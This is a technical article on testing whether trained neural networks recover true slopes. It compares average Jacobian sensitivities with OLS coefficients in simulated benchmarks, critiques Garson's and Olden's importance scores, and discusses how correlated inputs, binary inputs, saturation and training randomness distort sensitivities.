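The first network is the only correct one, and the only one whose average sensitivity differs from the OLS slope. The second learned the regression line instead of the curve. The third learned a curve that has the right shape but is the wrong size, and its average sensitivity matches the OLS slope by coincidence. The check detects the error in the third network but not in the second, for which the analyst has to look at prediction error. Both wrong networks have the same mean squared error beyond the noise, about 16% of the variance of x³. Agreement with OLS is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a curved relationship.

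The size of the gap is also a poor measure of curvature. With standard normal inputs, x³ produces no gap, although its slope rises from 0 at x = 0 to 12 at x = 2.

When the average sensitivity and the OLS slope really differ, which one to report depends on the question. The average sensitivity is the right summary for someone who wants to know how the average prediction would change if every case's input rose slightly, but it can be hard to estimate. With uniform inputs from −1 to 1, it equals (g(1) − g(−1))/2, so it depends entirely on the curve's values at the two ends, where a network has data on only one side. OLS gives the slopes near the ends almost no weight. Kunievsky proves that, among weightings that fall to zero at the edges, the weights in W allow the most precise estimate if the noise has constant variance. That is a good reason to report W when data are scarce, unless the reader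 needs the plain average.

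## How do researchers test whether a trained network recovers known slopes?

Nobody knows the true slopes in real data, so researchers test networks on simulated data. Most published tests are fairly easy. They use independent inputs and simple rules, and several check only averages or rankings.

### The linear control experiment

Dixon and Polson's control experiment uses the rule

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

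In one test, researchers drew 400 samples of two independent, standard normal inputs, each with a true slope of 1. They fitted OLS, a network with no hidden layer, and a network with one hidden layer of ten tanh units. For the network with a hidden layer, the slope is an average sensitivity.

| Model | Slope for X₁ | Slope for X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| True rule | 1 | 1 |
| OLS | 1.015 | 1.018 |
| Network with no hidden layer | 1.018 | 1.021 |
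| Network with ten tanh units | 1.014 | 1.022 |

All three models overshoot by about 0.02 because they share the same sample. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of each OLS slope (the typical size of its sampling error) is 1/√400, or 0.05, so an overshoot of 0.02 is not unusual. Comparing the models with each other is more informative because most of the sampling error cancels. The tanh network is within 0.004 of OLS on both slopes, less than a tenth of a standard error.

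Dixon and Polson say that such a test separates the effects of nonlinearity from those of the optimiser and the software. That is a good reason to run it, but this version of the test would miss several kinds of error.

The test can't detect software that returns the sensitivities in the wrong order, because the true slopes are equal. It also can't detect a forgotten unit conversion, because both inputs have a standard deviation of 1. Equal slopes would also make the test too easy if the inputs were correlated. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9 and OLS slopes of 2 and 0, gradient descent was still far from the right slopes after ten steps. When both OLS slopes are 1, the same procedure reaches 0.95 for both after one step, because the whole signal lies in the direction in which the inputs vary most.

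Because the inputs are normally distributed, Stein's lemma implies that a network's average sensitivities equal the OLS slopes of its own predictions, even if the network is nonlinear. If the network had overfitted and learned X₁ + X₂ + 0.5X₁², its sensitivity to X₁ would be 1 + X₁, which ranges from −1 to 3 over most of the data, but the average would still be 1. The averages in the table therefore don't show that the network learned a linear function, so the analyst also has to look at the individual sensitivities.

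Dixon and Polson also seem to have done few training runs. Elsewhere in the same draft, they give an average of 0.987 for a network with ten tanh units, while the table above gives 1.014. The difference of 0.027 is several times larger than any gap between the network and OLS in the table. Without repeated runs, a reader can't tell how much of it comes from the data and how much from the starting weights.

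### Ten slopes and a curved benchmark

Dixon and Polson's step test uses ten uniform inputs whose slopes rise in steps of one:

Y = X₁ + 2X₂ + 3X₃ + ⋯ + 10X₁₀

Researchers compared the network's sensitivities with two older importance scores, Garson's and Olden's, and reported that only the sensitivities agreed with how a linear regression would treat the inputs.

This test is better than the first because the unequal slopes would expose a mix-up between inputs, and Stein's lemma no longer guarantees the average. The small slopes are also hard to get right. When independent inputs have equal variances, each contributes to the variance of the outcome in proportion to its squared slope, so X₁₀ accounts for 100/385 of the variance, or 26%, and X₁ for 1/385, or 0.26%. A network that ignored X₁ could still explain 99.7% of the variance, so good predictions are almost no evidence that its slope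 for X₁ is right.

For a curved rule, Dixon and Polson used a benchmark that Jerome Friedman introduced in 1991:

Y = 10 sin(πX₁X₂) + 20(X₃ − 0.5)² + 10X₄ + 5X₅ + noise

Ten inputs are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the last five have no effect. A network with eight hidden units and a weight penalty of 0.01, fitted to 500 observations, explained 94% of the outcome's variance in cross-validation (R² = 0.94). If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the true rule would explain only about 96%, so the network predicted nearly as well as possible.

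They used the benchmark to rank the inputs and their interactions. A stricter test would compare the network's sensitivity at each observation with the true one, which comes from differentiating the rule:

| Input | True sensitivity | Average | Average ignoring sign | OLS slope, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 10πX₂ cos(πX₁X₂) | 6.37 | 10 | 6.72 |
| X₂ | 10πX₁ cos(πX₁X₂) | 6.37 | 10 | 6.72 |
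| X₃ | 40(X₃ − 0.5) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| X₄ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| X₅ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| X₆ to X₁₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average sensitivity to X₃ is zero, the same as for the five irrelevant inputs, because the curve falls on one side of 0.5 and rises equally on the other. The median is also zero, so ranking inputs by the absolute value of the median, as Dixon and Polson do for their stock data, would place X₃ among the irrelevant inputs. Averaging the absolute values of the sensitivities avoids this problem and gives each of the first four inputs a score of 10.

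The interaction effect between X₁ and X₂ also averages exactly zero over the whole range, although it is 31 when both inputs are 0 and about −71 when both are 0.9. An analyst who looked only at signed averages could conclude that a perfect network had learned neither the effect of X₃ nor the interaction.

*NeuralSens* includes a simpler test that also checks how much the sensitivities vary. The data follow Y = X₁² − 0.5X₂ plus a little noise, with standard normal inputs and an irrelevant X₃. The true sensitivities are 2X₁, −0.5 and 0, so the sensitivity to X₁ should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A network with ten hidden units came close to both values. For X₃, the mean was −0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.03. The average for X₂ was also about the right size, but the values *NeuralSens* prints for two individual observations are −0.45 and −0.35 instead of −0.5. So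 errors of 10% to 30% at single points can be hidden by an average.

The same paper repeats the training many more times than Dixon and Polson did, with 50 networks for each of three sizes (1, 10 and 20 hidden units), each starting from different random weights. When the networks had enough units to predict well, the sensitivity measures hardly changed between runs. One unit is not enough for this rule, because a single S-shaped curve can't both fall and rise. All the networks used the same simulated dataset, so the spread between runs reflects only the randomness of training, not sampling error.

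### Garson's and Olden's scores

Garson's and Olden's scores use only the weights of the trained network. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, let wₖⱼ be the weight from input j to hidden unit k, and vₖ the weight from that unit to the output. Then

Olden's score for input j = Σₖ vₖ wₖⱼ

Garson's score for input j = Σₖ |vₖ| (|wₖⱼ| / Σᵢ |wₖᵢ|) / Σₖ |vₖ|

Olden's score for an input is found by multiplying the weights along each path from that input to the output, then adding the products. Garson's score is found by dividing each hidden unit's output weight among the inputs, in proportion to the size of their weights into that unit. An input's score is its share of the total across all hidden units.

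A sensitivity is Σₖ vₖ wₖⱼ dₖ, where dₖ is the slope of unit k's activation function at the current input. Olden's score sets every dₖ to 1. This is correct for linear activation functions, and *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes that an input's contribution in such a network can be read directly from the linear coefficients. It generally isn't correct for tanh units. In the earlier example f = 2 tanh(x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂), Olden's scores are 3 and 1. These equal the sensitivities at (0, 0), but the average sensitivities over independent standard normal inputs were 1.44 and 0.48, less than half as large.

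The ratio between the scores is right in that example, but it can also be wrong, even for a network that is exactly linear over the data:

f = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂ + 100) − 100

As long as x₂ stays above −100, this equals x₁ + x₂, so both slopes are 1. Olden's scores are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, because the score counts both units that carry x₁ even though they are never on at the same time. Such a network would pass the linear control experiment if judged by its sensitivities but fail if judged by Olden's scores.

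Olden's score can also differ between two networks that compute the same function. For example, tanh(x) equals 2 × logistic(2x) − 1, where the logistic function is an S-shaped curve like tanh but runs from 0 to 1. A network that computes this function with a tanh unit gets a score of 1, while one that uses a logistic unit gets 2 × 2 = 4. This helps explain why *NeuralSens* describes Olden's method as relying heavily on the network's structure and starting weights.

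Garson's score is further from a slope. In the two-unit tanh example, it gives each input 50%, although the average sensitivity to x₁ is three times that to x₂. This is because the score uses absolute values, so it doesn't account for the partial cancellation between the paths from x₂. Absolute values also remove the direction of the effect, which is Dixon and Polson's main objection. Because the scores are shares, they can't return the slopes even in the best case. In the step test, a network with a single hidden unit and the right proportions would give X₁ 1.8% and X₁₀ 18.2%, instead of 1 and 10.

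More than one formula is called Garson's. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses the version above. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* uses a version in which the output weights cancel, so every hidden unit counts equally, even one that barely affects the output. For the network 10 tanh(3x₁ + x₂) + 0.1 tanh(x₁ + 3x₂), the first version gives x₁ a share of 75% and the second gives it 50%.

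Olden's score has nevertheless done well in a simulation study. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) compared several methods on data for which the true importance of each input was known. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for Olden's score and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others, with Garson's the lowest. This is compatible with the step test, because a score can rank the inputs perfectly and still get their slopes wrong, for example by doubling every slope.

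Both scores are quick to compute because they need no data. Garson's is still used despite its poor record, for example in *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* (2026). Neither score is suitable for comparison with a regression coefficient.

### Interactions between gene positions

Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) describes a larger test, in which interactions matter as much as slopes. The data are 10,000 simulated genomes with 64 positions. Each position holds one of two equally common variants, coded −1 and 1. The genomes determine five traits by the rule

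trait = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where the second sum runs over 32 pairs, and each position belongs to one pair. The additive effects βᵢ account for all the variance in the first trait but only 12% in the fifth. The positions are independent, and the main test has no noise.

The network has two hidden layers of 1,024 units each and no biases. Its activation function is leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. On test genomes its R² was between 0.970 and 0.997.

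If the network has learned the rule, its sensitivity to position i should be βᵢ + βᵢⱼxⱼ. Suppose βᵢ is 0.3 and βᵢⱼ is 0.2. The sensitivity is then 0.5 in genomes where xⱼ is 1 and 0.1 where xⱼ is −1. Their average is 0.3, the additive effect, and half their difference is 0.2, the interaction. Arcadia Science averaged the Jacobians over the test genomes to estimate the additive effects. For each pair of positions, it then averaged the Jacobians separately for the four combinations of variants and combined those averages to estimate the interaction. As in the earlier ReLU example, comparing first derivatives at inputs a whole step apart reveals interactions that the Hessian misses.

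The average sensitivities matched the true additive effects closely for all five traits. The estimated interactions across all 2,016 possible pairs were roughly proportional to the true ones, at about 0.86 times their size.

Arcadia Science suspects that the weight penalty caused this shrinkage. The lack of biases may also contribute. For a trait equal to x₁x₂, the products of each input and its true sensitivity add up to twice the trait. In a ReLU or leaky ReLU network without biases, these products must add up to the prediction, so the network can't both predict the trait correctly and have the true sensitivities. With two inputs, if the network predicted perfectly, the method would return exactly half the true interaction. With 64 positions, small compensating changes in the sensitivities to the other 62 can make up most of the difference. The method could therefore do much worse with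 few inputs, unless the network has biases.

The data also can't determine the derivatives, because each input takes only the values −1 and 1. For example, x and x³ are equal at both values, but the slope of x there is 1 and the slope of x³ is 3. The close match for the additive effects therefore depends on how this kind of network interpolates between the two values. Using half the difference between the predictions at 1 and at −1 instead of the derivative would avoid this problem.

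The test also doesn't compare the network with a strong alternative. Arcadia Science acknowledges that a linear model could find the additive effects just as easily. With no noise and 8,500 training genomes, an OLS regression with the 64 positions and all 2,016 pairwise products would also recover the interactions exactly. The simulation is good evidence that a network's Jacobians contain the interactions it has learned, but not that a network is the best way to find them.

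In an appendix, Arcadia Science added enough noise that the genomes explained only 25% of the variance in each trait. For the second trait, the network's R² fell to 0.15, below the 0.20 that the additive effects alone could explain. Its estimated interactions still lined up with the true ones, though false interactions added a lot of scatter. An analyst who looked only at the R² would probably have assumed the network had learned no interactions.

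Arcadia Science overstates the shrinkage in the results with noise. The average sensitivities were about 0.45 of the true additive effects, which it treats as heavy shrinkage. But adding the noise involved halving all the genetic effects to keep the total variance the same, and the published code plots the sensitivities against the effects before halving. With no shrinkage the ratio would be 0.5, so the actual shrinkage is only about 10%.

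Averaging the estimates from 25 networks largely removed the false interactions. The code draws new noise for each network, so together the 25 networks had 25 independent measurements of every trait. Someone with a single real dataset can retrain the network 25 times but can't redraw the noise, so they would probably see a smaller improvement.

### A test protocol

A reader can fix most of these weaknesses with two simulated datasets. The first has a linear rule with unequal slopes, different units and correlated inputs:

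Y = 2X₁ − 0.1X₂ + noise

The inputs X₁, X₂ and X₃ and the noise are all normally distributed. X₂ has a standard deviation of 10, and the others have standard deviations of 1. X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.8, and X₃ is irrelevant to the output. With 400 observations, the standard error of the OLS slope for X₁ is about 0.083, compared with 0.05 if the inputs were uncorrelated.

The second dataset has a curve, an interaction and an irrelevant input X₄. Its inputs are independent and uniform from −1 to 1, so that the average sensitivities and the OLS slopes can differ:

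Y = X₁³ + X₂ + 2X₂X₃ + noise

| Input | True sensitivity | Average | OLS slope, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 3X₁² | 1 | 0.6 |
| X₂ | 1 + 2X₃ | 1 | 1 |
| X₃ | 2X₂ | 0 | 0 |
| X₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The steps run from the easiest to the hardest, so that each failure has few possible causes.

1. **Check the derivatives.** Compare a few of the network's sensitivities with central finite differences. A clear mismatch means that the code is wrong, for example because it differentiates the training error instead of the prediction.

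2. **Fit a network with no hidden layer to the linear data.** Use no penalty and no early stopping, and convert the slopes back to the original units. They should match OLS to about three decimal places. If they don't, the likely causes are unfinished training, swapped inputs or a mistake in the conversion. Training that stops far too early can even give X₂ a positive slope, because the correlation lets it take over part of the effect of X₁.

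3. **Add a hidden layer and fit the same data.** Use the penalty and stopping rule intended for the real analysis. Compare both the average and the individual sensitivities with the OLS slopes. If the averages agree but the individual values scatter widely, the network has bent towards the noise. If the averages are also off, the penalty or the stopping rule is the first thing to change.

4. **Fit the curved data.** At each point in a fresh test set, compare the network's sensitivities with the formulas in the table. An average near 0.6 for X₁ suggests that the network has learned the regression line instead of the curve. Sensitivities to X₃ that stay near zero everywhere mean that it has missed the interaction. Once the network passes, repeat this step with correlated inputs, which are harder.

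5. **Repeat steps 3 and 4 with different random seeds.** Train about 20 networks on the same dataset from different starting weights, then train one network on each of 20 new datasets. The spread in the first set comes from training alone, while the second also includes sampling error. If the slope for X₁ in the linear data varies by 0.08 or more between starting weights, training adds as much uncertainty as the sample does, and the analyst should average several networks instead of trusting one.

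6. **Change the sample size.** Use 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 observations. The typical error of the OLS slopes on the linear data halves each time the sample quadruples. The network's error should keep falling too, on both datasets. If it levels off, the cause is probably the penalty, the stopping rule or too few hidden units, and collecting more data won't help.

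## When does a network that predicts well give wrong sensitivities?

With real data, an analyst can usually check only the prediction error, and it is a poor guide to the slopes. Take

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x)

The function x + 0.01 sin(100x) is never more than 0.01 from the line x, but its slope, 1 + cos(100x), ranges from 0 to 2. Raising the 100 inside the sine to 1,000 leaves the predictions just as accurate, but the slope then ranges from −9 to 11.

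The wiggle would be very hard to detect in noisy data. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the wiggle adds only 0.00005 to a mean squared error of 1. Even an analyst who knew the wiggle's exact frequency would need about 80,000 observations before its estimated height was twice the standard error.

With a single input, accurate predictions limit the error in the average sensitivity, but not in the sensitivities at individual points. If x is uniform from −1 to 1, the average slope is (f(1) − f(−1))/2, so prediction errors of at most 0.01 can shift it by at most 0.01. For a standard normal input, Stein's lemma gives a limit of 0.008.

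### What training enforces

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1990 that a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and enough hidden units can approximate a smooth function and its derivatives together, as closely as desired over a bounded range. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training measures error only in the outputs at the training points, so any accuracy in the derivatives is a by-product.

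How good a by-product depends on curvature. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks*, use the inequality

(slope error)² ≤ prediction error × curvature error

where each error is a root mean square and curvature means second derivatives. In the wiggle example the three errors are 0.71, 0.0071 and 71, and the two sides are equal. They are equal whenever the error is a wave of a single frequency.

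The researchers fitted three types of model to 120 physics equations. In 356 of the 360 fits, the slope error was within a factor of two of the value that equality would give. Cutting the prediction error to a quarter therefore only halves the slope error, unless the curvature also improves. Ordinary tanh networks often had too much curvature. On 25 of the equations, their curvature exceeded the true amount by more than 10%, and in the worst case it was 3.3 times the true amount.

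The inequality doesn't help with the simplest error, a wrong constant slope. If the true function is x and the network has learned 0.9x, the curvature error is zero but the slope error is 0.1. The proof assumes that errors vanish at infinity, which this one does not. Ibata and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality is only approximate on a limited range. It would be useless for a linear control experiment.

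People who use a network's derivatives don't always check them. According to *Water-network decisions share one hydraulic gradient* (2026), the literature on networks that imitate water-pipe simulators reports prediction errors but no gradient errors, even where engineers use the network for its gradient.

### Correlated inputs

With several inputs, even the average sensitivity can be wrong. Suppose x₂ always equals x₁. Then x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ both equal 2x₁, so they give the same predictions, but their slopes are (1, 1) and (3, −1). More data of the same kind can't be used to tell which slopes are right, because it determines only their sum, which is the effect of raising both inputs together.

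A nonlinear network has even more freedom. If x₁ = x₂ throughout the data, it can add (x₁ − x₂) × g(x₁, x₂) to its output, for any smooth function g, without changing its predictions on the data. This raises the sensitivity to x₁ by g and lowers the sensitivity to x₂ by g, so both can vary arbitrarily from one observation to the next.

OLS has the same problem, but the problem is visible in its output, whereas a Jacobian comes without standard errors. OLS has no unique solution when two inputs are exact copies, and the standard errors of their slopes grow when they are near-copies. For 400 observations, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of each slope is 0.35, compared with 0.05 for uncorrelated inputs. The standard error of the sum of the two correlated inputs' slopes is only 0.05.

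Retraining the network may not reveal the error either. In a linear network, a weight penalty splits the effect almost evenly between nearly identical inputs, and so does gradient descent from small starting weights if it stops early. Every run could then give slopes close to (1, 1) when the true rule is 2x₁.

Aires, Prigent and Rossow (2004), in *Neural network uncertainty assessment using Bayesian statistics*, encountered this problem with satellite data. Their network estimated surface temperature, water vapour and the surface's microwave emissivities (how strongly it emits at each frequency) from microwave and infrared measurements over land. They estimated the uncertainty of the network's weights and used random simulation to test how robust the Jacobians were. In a companion paper on Jacobians, Aires and colleagues call the correlations between inputs "a major concern" for anyone interpreting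 such a model's internals.

Their remedy uses principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the inputs, ordered by how much they vary. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, the first component is proportional to x₁ + x₂ and accounts for 99.5% of the total variance. The second is proportional to x₁ − x₂. A network that receives only the first component can't use the difference between the inputs, so its Jacobian can't vary between (1, 1) and (3, −1).

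This makes the slopes stable but not necessarily correct. A network given only x₁ + x₂ must have equal sensitivities to x₁ and x₂, whatever the true rule is. *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* (2025) points out that explanations of such a network refer to the components, so the analyst needs the loadings, the weights that define each component, to map the explanations back to the original inputs.

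Dixon and colleagues compress their company characteristics by partial least squares, which chooses weighted sums that vary together with the outcome. Their portfolios had information ratios (excess return relative to its variability) about 1.2 times those from a network without this step. This is evidence that the compression improves prediction, but not that it improves the slopes. If the true rule is 2x₁ and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.99, a single partial least squares component gives slopes of 1.005 and 0.995 instead of the true 2 and 0. When two inputs are this strongly correlated, reporting their joint effect, the sum of the two sensitivities, would be more honest than choosing a split.

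*On the Importance of the Jacobian of a DNN Observation Operator* (Shan, Steele‐Dunne and colleagues, 2026) shows the same failure in a synthetic experiment, where the truth is known. In land data assimilation, scientists use satellite measurements to correct a model's soil moisture estimates, and the Jacobian determines how much each measurement changes the estimate. One network predicted the satellite signal from leaf area and surface soil moisture. Another used leaf area and soil moisture at several depths, which gave it partly redundant inputs. With the redundant inputs, the Jacobians were physically implausible even though the predictions were strong. Corrections made with these Jacobians still improved the soil moisture estimates.

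Errors in the training inputs had a similar effect, as theory would suggest. In a linear relationship with normally distributed variables and errors, if an input's random error has a quarter of the variance of its true values, the best slope for predicting from the recorded input is 0.8 times the physical slope. A network that predicts as well as possible from the recorded input will therefore give the wrong physical slope.

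### Yes-or-no inputs

The data contain no smokers with a smoking status of 0.5, so nothing fixes the shape of a network's curve between 0 and 1. Suppose the curve is

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5)))

When an input x is always 0 or 1 in the data, a network's prediction can rise from 0.00005 at x = 0 to 0.99995 at x = 1, with a derivative of about 0.001 at both values and 5 halfway between them. Averaging the sensitivities over the data would then give an effect of 0.001, although changing x from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by almost exactly 1.

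A regression's dummy coefficient should therefore be compared with the difference between the network's predictions with the dummy set to 1 and to 0, as with smoking status in the insurance data. This difference varies with the other inputs, so the analyst can calculate it for each person and then average.

If the analyst has standardised a binary input, its two values are no longer 0 and 1. When 20% of people smoke, for example, a standardised smoking indicator takes the values −0.5 and 2, and those are the values to put into the network. For an input with several categories, such as region, all its columns have to change together. If the analyst sets "south" to 1 but leaves "north-east" at 1, the input describes someone who lives in both regions.

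### Flat curves

A hidden unit saturates when its weighted sum is so far from zero that its activation curve is almost flat, as tanh(x) is at x = 3. The tiny sensitivity there is correct for small changes, but it doesn't show how far the output would fall if x dropped to 0. A sensitivity near zero can therefore mean either that an input has no effect or that its effect has reached its limit.

A classifier's output probability can also saturate, but differentiating the log-odds instead avoids this. If that derivative is also near zero, the cause is inside the network.

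In *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018) trained 100 networks on 8,418 answers from a survey in Singapore, in which people chose between walking, public transport, ride sharing, driving and a self-driving car. They randomly chose each network's settings, such as the number of layers and the strength of the penalties. In many of the networks, the curve of driving probability against driving cost was nearly flat. On average the networks predicted that 80% of trips would be by car, when the true share was 44.5%. That suggests some of them predicted driving for nearly everyone, so the flat curves are probably a sign of bad settings more than of saturation. Most of the flat curves disappeared when the researchers picked the settings with the best prediction accuracy.

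### A hundred networks from the same data

Wang and colleagues then trained a network with the best settings another 100 times on the same data, changing only the randomness of training. The predictions were stable. The average predicted share of driving was 46.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points between runs. The slopes were not. The table shows some of their elasticities, the percentage change in the probability of choosing a travel mode when an input rises by 1%:

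| Travel mode | Input | Average over 100 runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Walking time | −5.3 | 6.9 |
| Public transport | Fare | −4.3 | 9.6 |
| Driving | Cost of driving | −1.9 | 5.0 |
| Driving | Age | 0.9 | 13.7 |

The first three averages have the expected sign. But if the elasticities were normally distributed across runs, about a third of the networks would imply that more people drive when driving costs more. An analyst who trained only one network could easily have got one of these.

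Prediction accuracy would not have identified the bad runs. Three of the networks had similar accuracies (60.2%, 59.5% and 58.6%) but very different curves of the probability of driving against cost. In the most accurate, the probability fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rose from $7 to $9. In the least accurate, the probability rose steeply at costs above $25, where there were few observations.

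(For the steep drop, Wang and colleagues report a peak slope of about 6.5 percentage points per dollar. This can't be right, because the average slope between $7 and $9 is 44 points per dollar. They put the gap down to the difference between slopes at a point and over an interval, but the steepest point can't be less steep than the average. A mistake with units seems more likely.)

Ratios of slopes are even less stable than the slopes themselves. For example, the value of time, the amount a person would pay to save an hour, is the sensitivity to travel time divided by the sensitivity to cost. When the sensitivity to cost is near zero, a small error in it can greatly change the ratio or reverse its sign, so the median is a better summary than the mean. In one network the median value of time was about $27 per hour, which is plausible, but a sizeable share of individuals had negative values.

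In the *NeuralSens* test described earlier, which had three independent inputs and very little noise, sensitivities hardly changed over 50 runs. The travel data had 25 inputs and noisy choices, and the network had five hidden layers, so the network could predict equally well in many more ways.

Belrose and Scherlis (2024) offer a partial explanation in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*. They studied a different Jacobian, the derivatives of a network's trained weights with respect to its starting weights. Many changes to the starting weights passed through training almost intact. They had virtually no effect on the network's outputs for data like the training data, but they did affect its outputs far from that data. This fits the disagreement above $25 well. It also gives reason to expect wrong sensitivities when inputs are correlated, since changing one input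 alone moves away from the data.

*Neural Network Surrogates for Free Energy Computation of Complex Chemical Systems* (2025) examined the Jacobian errors of a network that predicted a coordination number, which is roughly a count of neighbouring atoms and changes almost in jumps. On randomised arrangements of atoms, the Jacobians were poor in the steep regions outside the usual range. On arrangements from a realistic simulation, the errors were concentrated tightly around zero. A single error figure for a network's derivatives therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on.

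Averaging over several networks is the easiest way to reduce run-to-run variation. The derivative of an average prediction is the average of the derivatives, so the analyst can average the Jacobians. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so averaging ten networks would reduce the standard deviation for walking time from 6.9 to about 2.2. In the Singapore data, the average curve fell smoothly over most of the range and rose only slightly above $25.

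Averaging can't remove an error that the runs share. Above a driving cost of $20, the average of all 100 networks still implied that more expensive driving makes people less likely to take public transport, which is hard to believe. Averaging also doesn't reduce the sampling error, because every run used the same data.

### Penalties on the derivatives

Training can also take the derivatives into account directly. Aires, Schmitt and colleagues (1999) argued in *The “weight smoothing” regularization of MLP for Jacobian stabilization* that low output error is not always enough, and proposed adding a quality criterion for the Jacobians to training. Such a criterion is hard to choose without knowing the true slopes.

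Penalising large derivatives, a common choice in computer science, shrinks correct slopes as well as those caused by a wiggle like the one in x + 0.01 sin(100x). In a network with no hidden layer, penalising squared slopes is ridge regression. A penalty on curvature would not shrink the slope of a straight line.

*Deep neural networks for choice analysis* (Feng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares a size penalty with a sign penalty on travel surveys from Chicago and London. The sign penalty applies only when a derivative has the wrong sign, meaning that a higher cost makes a travel mode more likely. For 10,000 Chicago trips, the probability of a travel mode fell as its own cost rose in 88.8% of cases with an ordinary network, but in only 70.6% to 85.7% with three versions of the size penalty. Strong size penalties also made the probability curves almost flat.

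The sign penalty worked much better. The table gives results, averaged over ten networks, for the version that acts on the probabilities. Log-likelihood measures prediction on test data. Values closer to zero are better, but they can be compared only within a row.

| Data | Correct signs, ordinary | Correct signs, penalised | Log-likelihood, ordinary | Log-likelihood, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
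| Chicago, 10,000 trips | 88.8% | 99.0% | −1351.9 | −1344.3 |
| London, 10,000 trips | 95.0% | 99.4% | −1292.0 | −1288.6 |
| Chicago, 1,000 trips | 66.4% | 98.5% | −375.1 | −367.9 |
| London, 1,000 trips | 90.4% | 99.9% | −322.6 | −328.8 |
| Chicago, tested on expensive trips | 31.7% | 85.7% | −1356.1 | −1243.5 |
| London, tested on expensive trips | 18.5% | 96.8% | −1137.9 | −1110.4 |

For the last two rows, the researchers trained the networks on the cheaper 80% of trips and tested them on the rest. In about 79% of the London cases, the ordinary network then predicted that a higher fare would attract passengers.

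Penalising wrong signs should produce right ones, so the log-likelihood columns are more informative. Prediction improved in five of the six rows, which suggests that many of the wrong signs were errors rather than unusual but real behaviour. The improvement doesn't show that the slopes have the right size. In the example with x₂ equal to x₁, requiring both slopes to be positive rules out (3, −1) but allows both (1.9, 0.1) and (1, 1).

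An analyst can instead build the sign into the model. Feng and colleagues tried this with TasteNet, in which a network uses a traveller's characteristics to produce coefficients for time and cost. Setting each coefficient to minus the exponential of the network's output keeps it negative. This version gave 99.9% correct signs on the 10,000 Chicago trips, but its log-likelihood was −1439.7, well below that of the penalised network. Using minus a ReLU instead also prevents positive coefficients but allows them to be exactly zero, and only 42.6% of cases then showed a clear fall in demand as cost rose.

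Ibata and colleagues reduced curvature by choosing a smaller model. They simulated 500,000 stars in a galactic disc, where the gravitational pull depends on a ratio of derivatives. They chose the network's size by how well its derivatives satisfied a known physical equation on held-out data, rather than by prediction error. This led them to a network with only four units, which recovered the pull with an error of about 0.015, in units where the pull itself is around 1. Few analysts outside physics have an equation like this to check their derivatives against.

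### Training on known derivatives

If the data come from a simulator, a network can be trained on the simulator's derivatives as well as its outputs. *Jacobian-Enforced Neural Networks (JENN) for Improved Data Assimilation Consistency in Dynamical Models* (Tian, 2024) takes this approach because machine-learning weather models forecast well but perform poorly in data assimilation. In tests on Lorenz 96, a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere, training on the derivatives made the network more suitable for assimilation. This is the most direct way to correct a network's sensitivities, but it requires true derivatives, which survey and medical data don't include.

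Latrémolière, Narayanappa and Vojtěchovský, in *Estimating the Jacobian matrix of an unknown multivariate function from sample values*, train a network to output the Jacobian from function values alone. For two nearby points x and x′, the training error is based on the approximation

F(x′) − F(x) ≈ J(x)(x′ − x)

This makes the slopes part of the training target, but noise in the outcomes limits their accuracy. If each outcome has noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the points are 0.1 apart, the slope estimated from a single pair has an error of about 14. The method also can't separate the effects of inputs that always move together, because that requires observations in which one input changes without the other.

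## What does the spread of a sensitivity mean, and how uncertain is its average?

A trained network has a sensitivity for every observation. The standard deviation, or spread, of these sensitivities describes how much the slope of one fitted network changes from one input to the next. It is easy to confuse with a standard error, like that of a regression coefficient, which describes how much the average slope would change if the analyst drew new data and fitted the model again.

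The spread of a sensitivity can be zero when the standard error of its average is not, and vice versa. A network with no hidden layer has the same sensitivity at every input, so its spread is zero, but with 400 observations its slope may have a standard error of 0.05. A network that has learned Y = X² from unlimited data with standard normal inputs has a spread of 2, but its average sensitivity is exactly 0, with a standard error of zero. With more data, the standard error shrinks towards zero, while the spread approaches the standard deviation of the true slopes.

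### Two hidden units or two hundred

In their 2019 draft, Dixon and Polson vary the width of a tanh network in the linear control experiment, which has 400 observations and true slopes of 1. The standard deviation of the first sensitivity falls from 0.109 with 2 hidden units to 0.026 with 200. Their table uses the label "C.I.", the usual abbreviation for confidence interval.

The true slope is the same everywhere, so all of this spread comes from the network's departure from a straight line. The OLS standard error doesn't depend on the network, and is about 0.05 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Someone who read 0.026 as a standard error would conclude that the 200-unit network estimates the slope twice as precisely as OLS does from the same data, which no unbiased estimator can do when the noise is normal.

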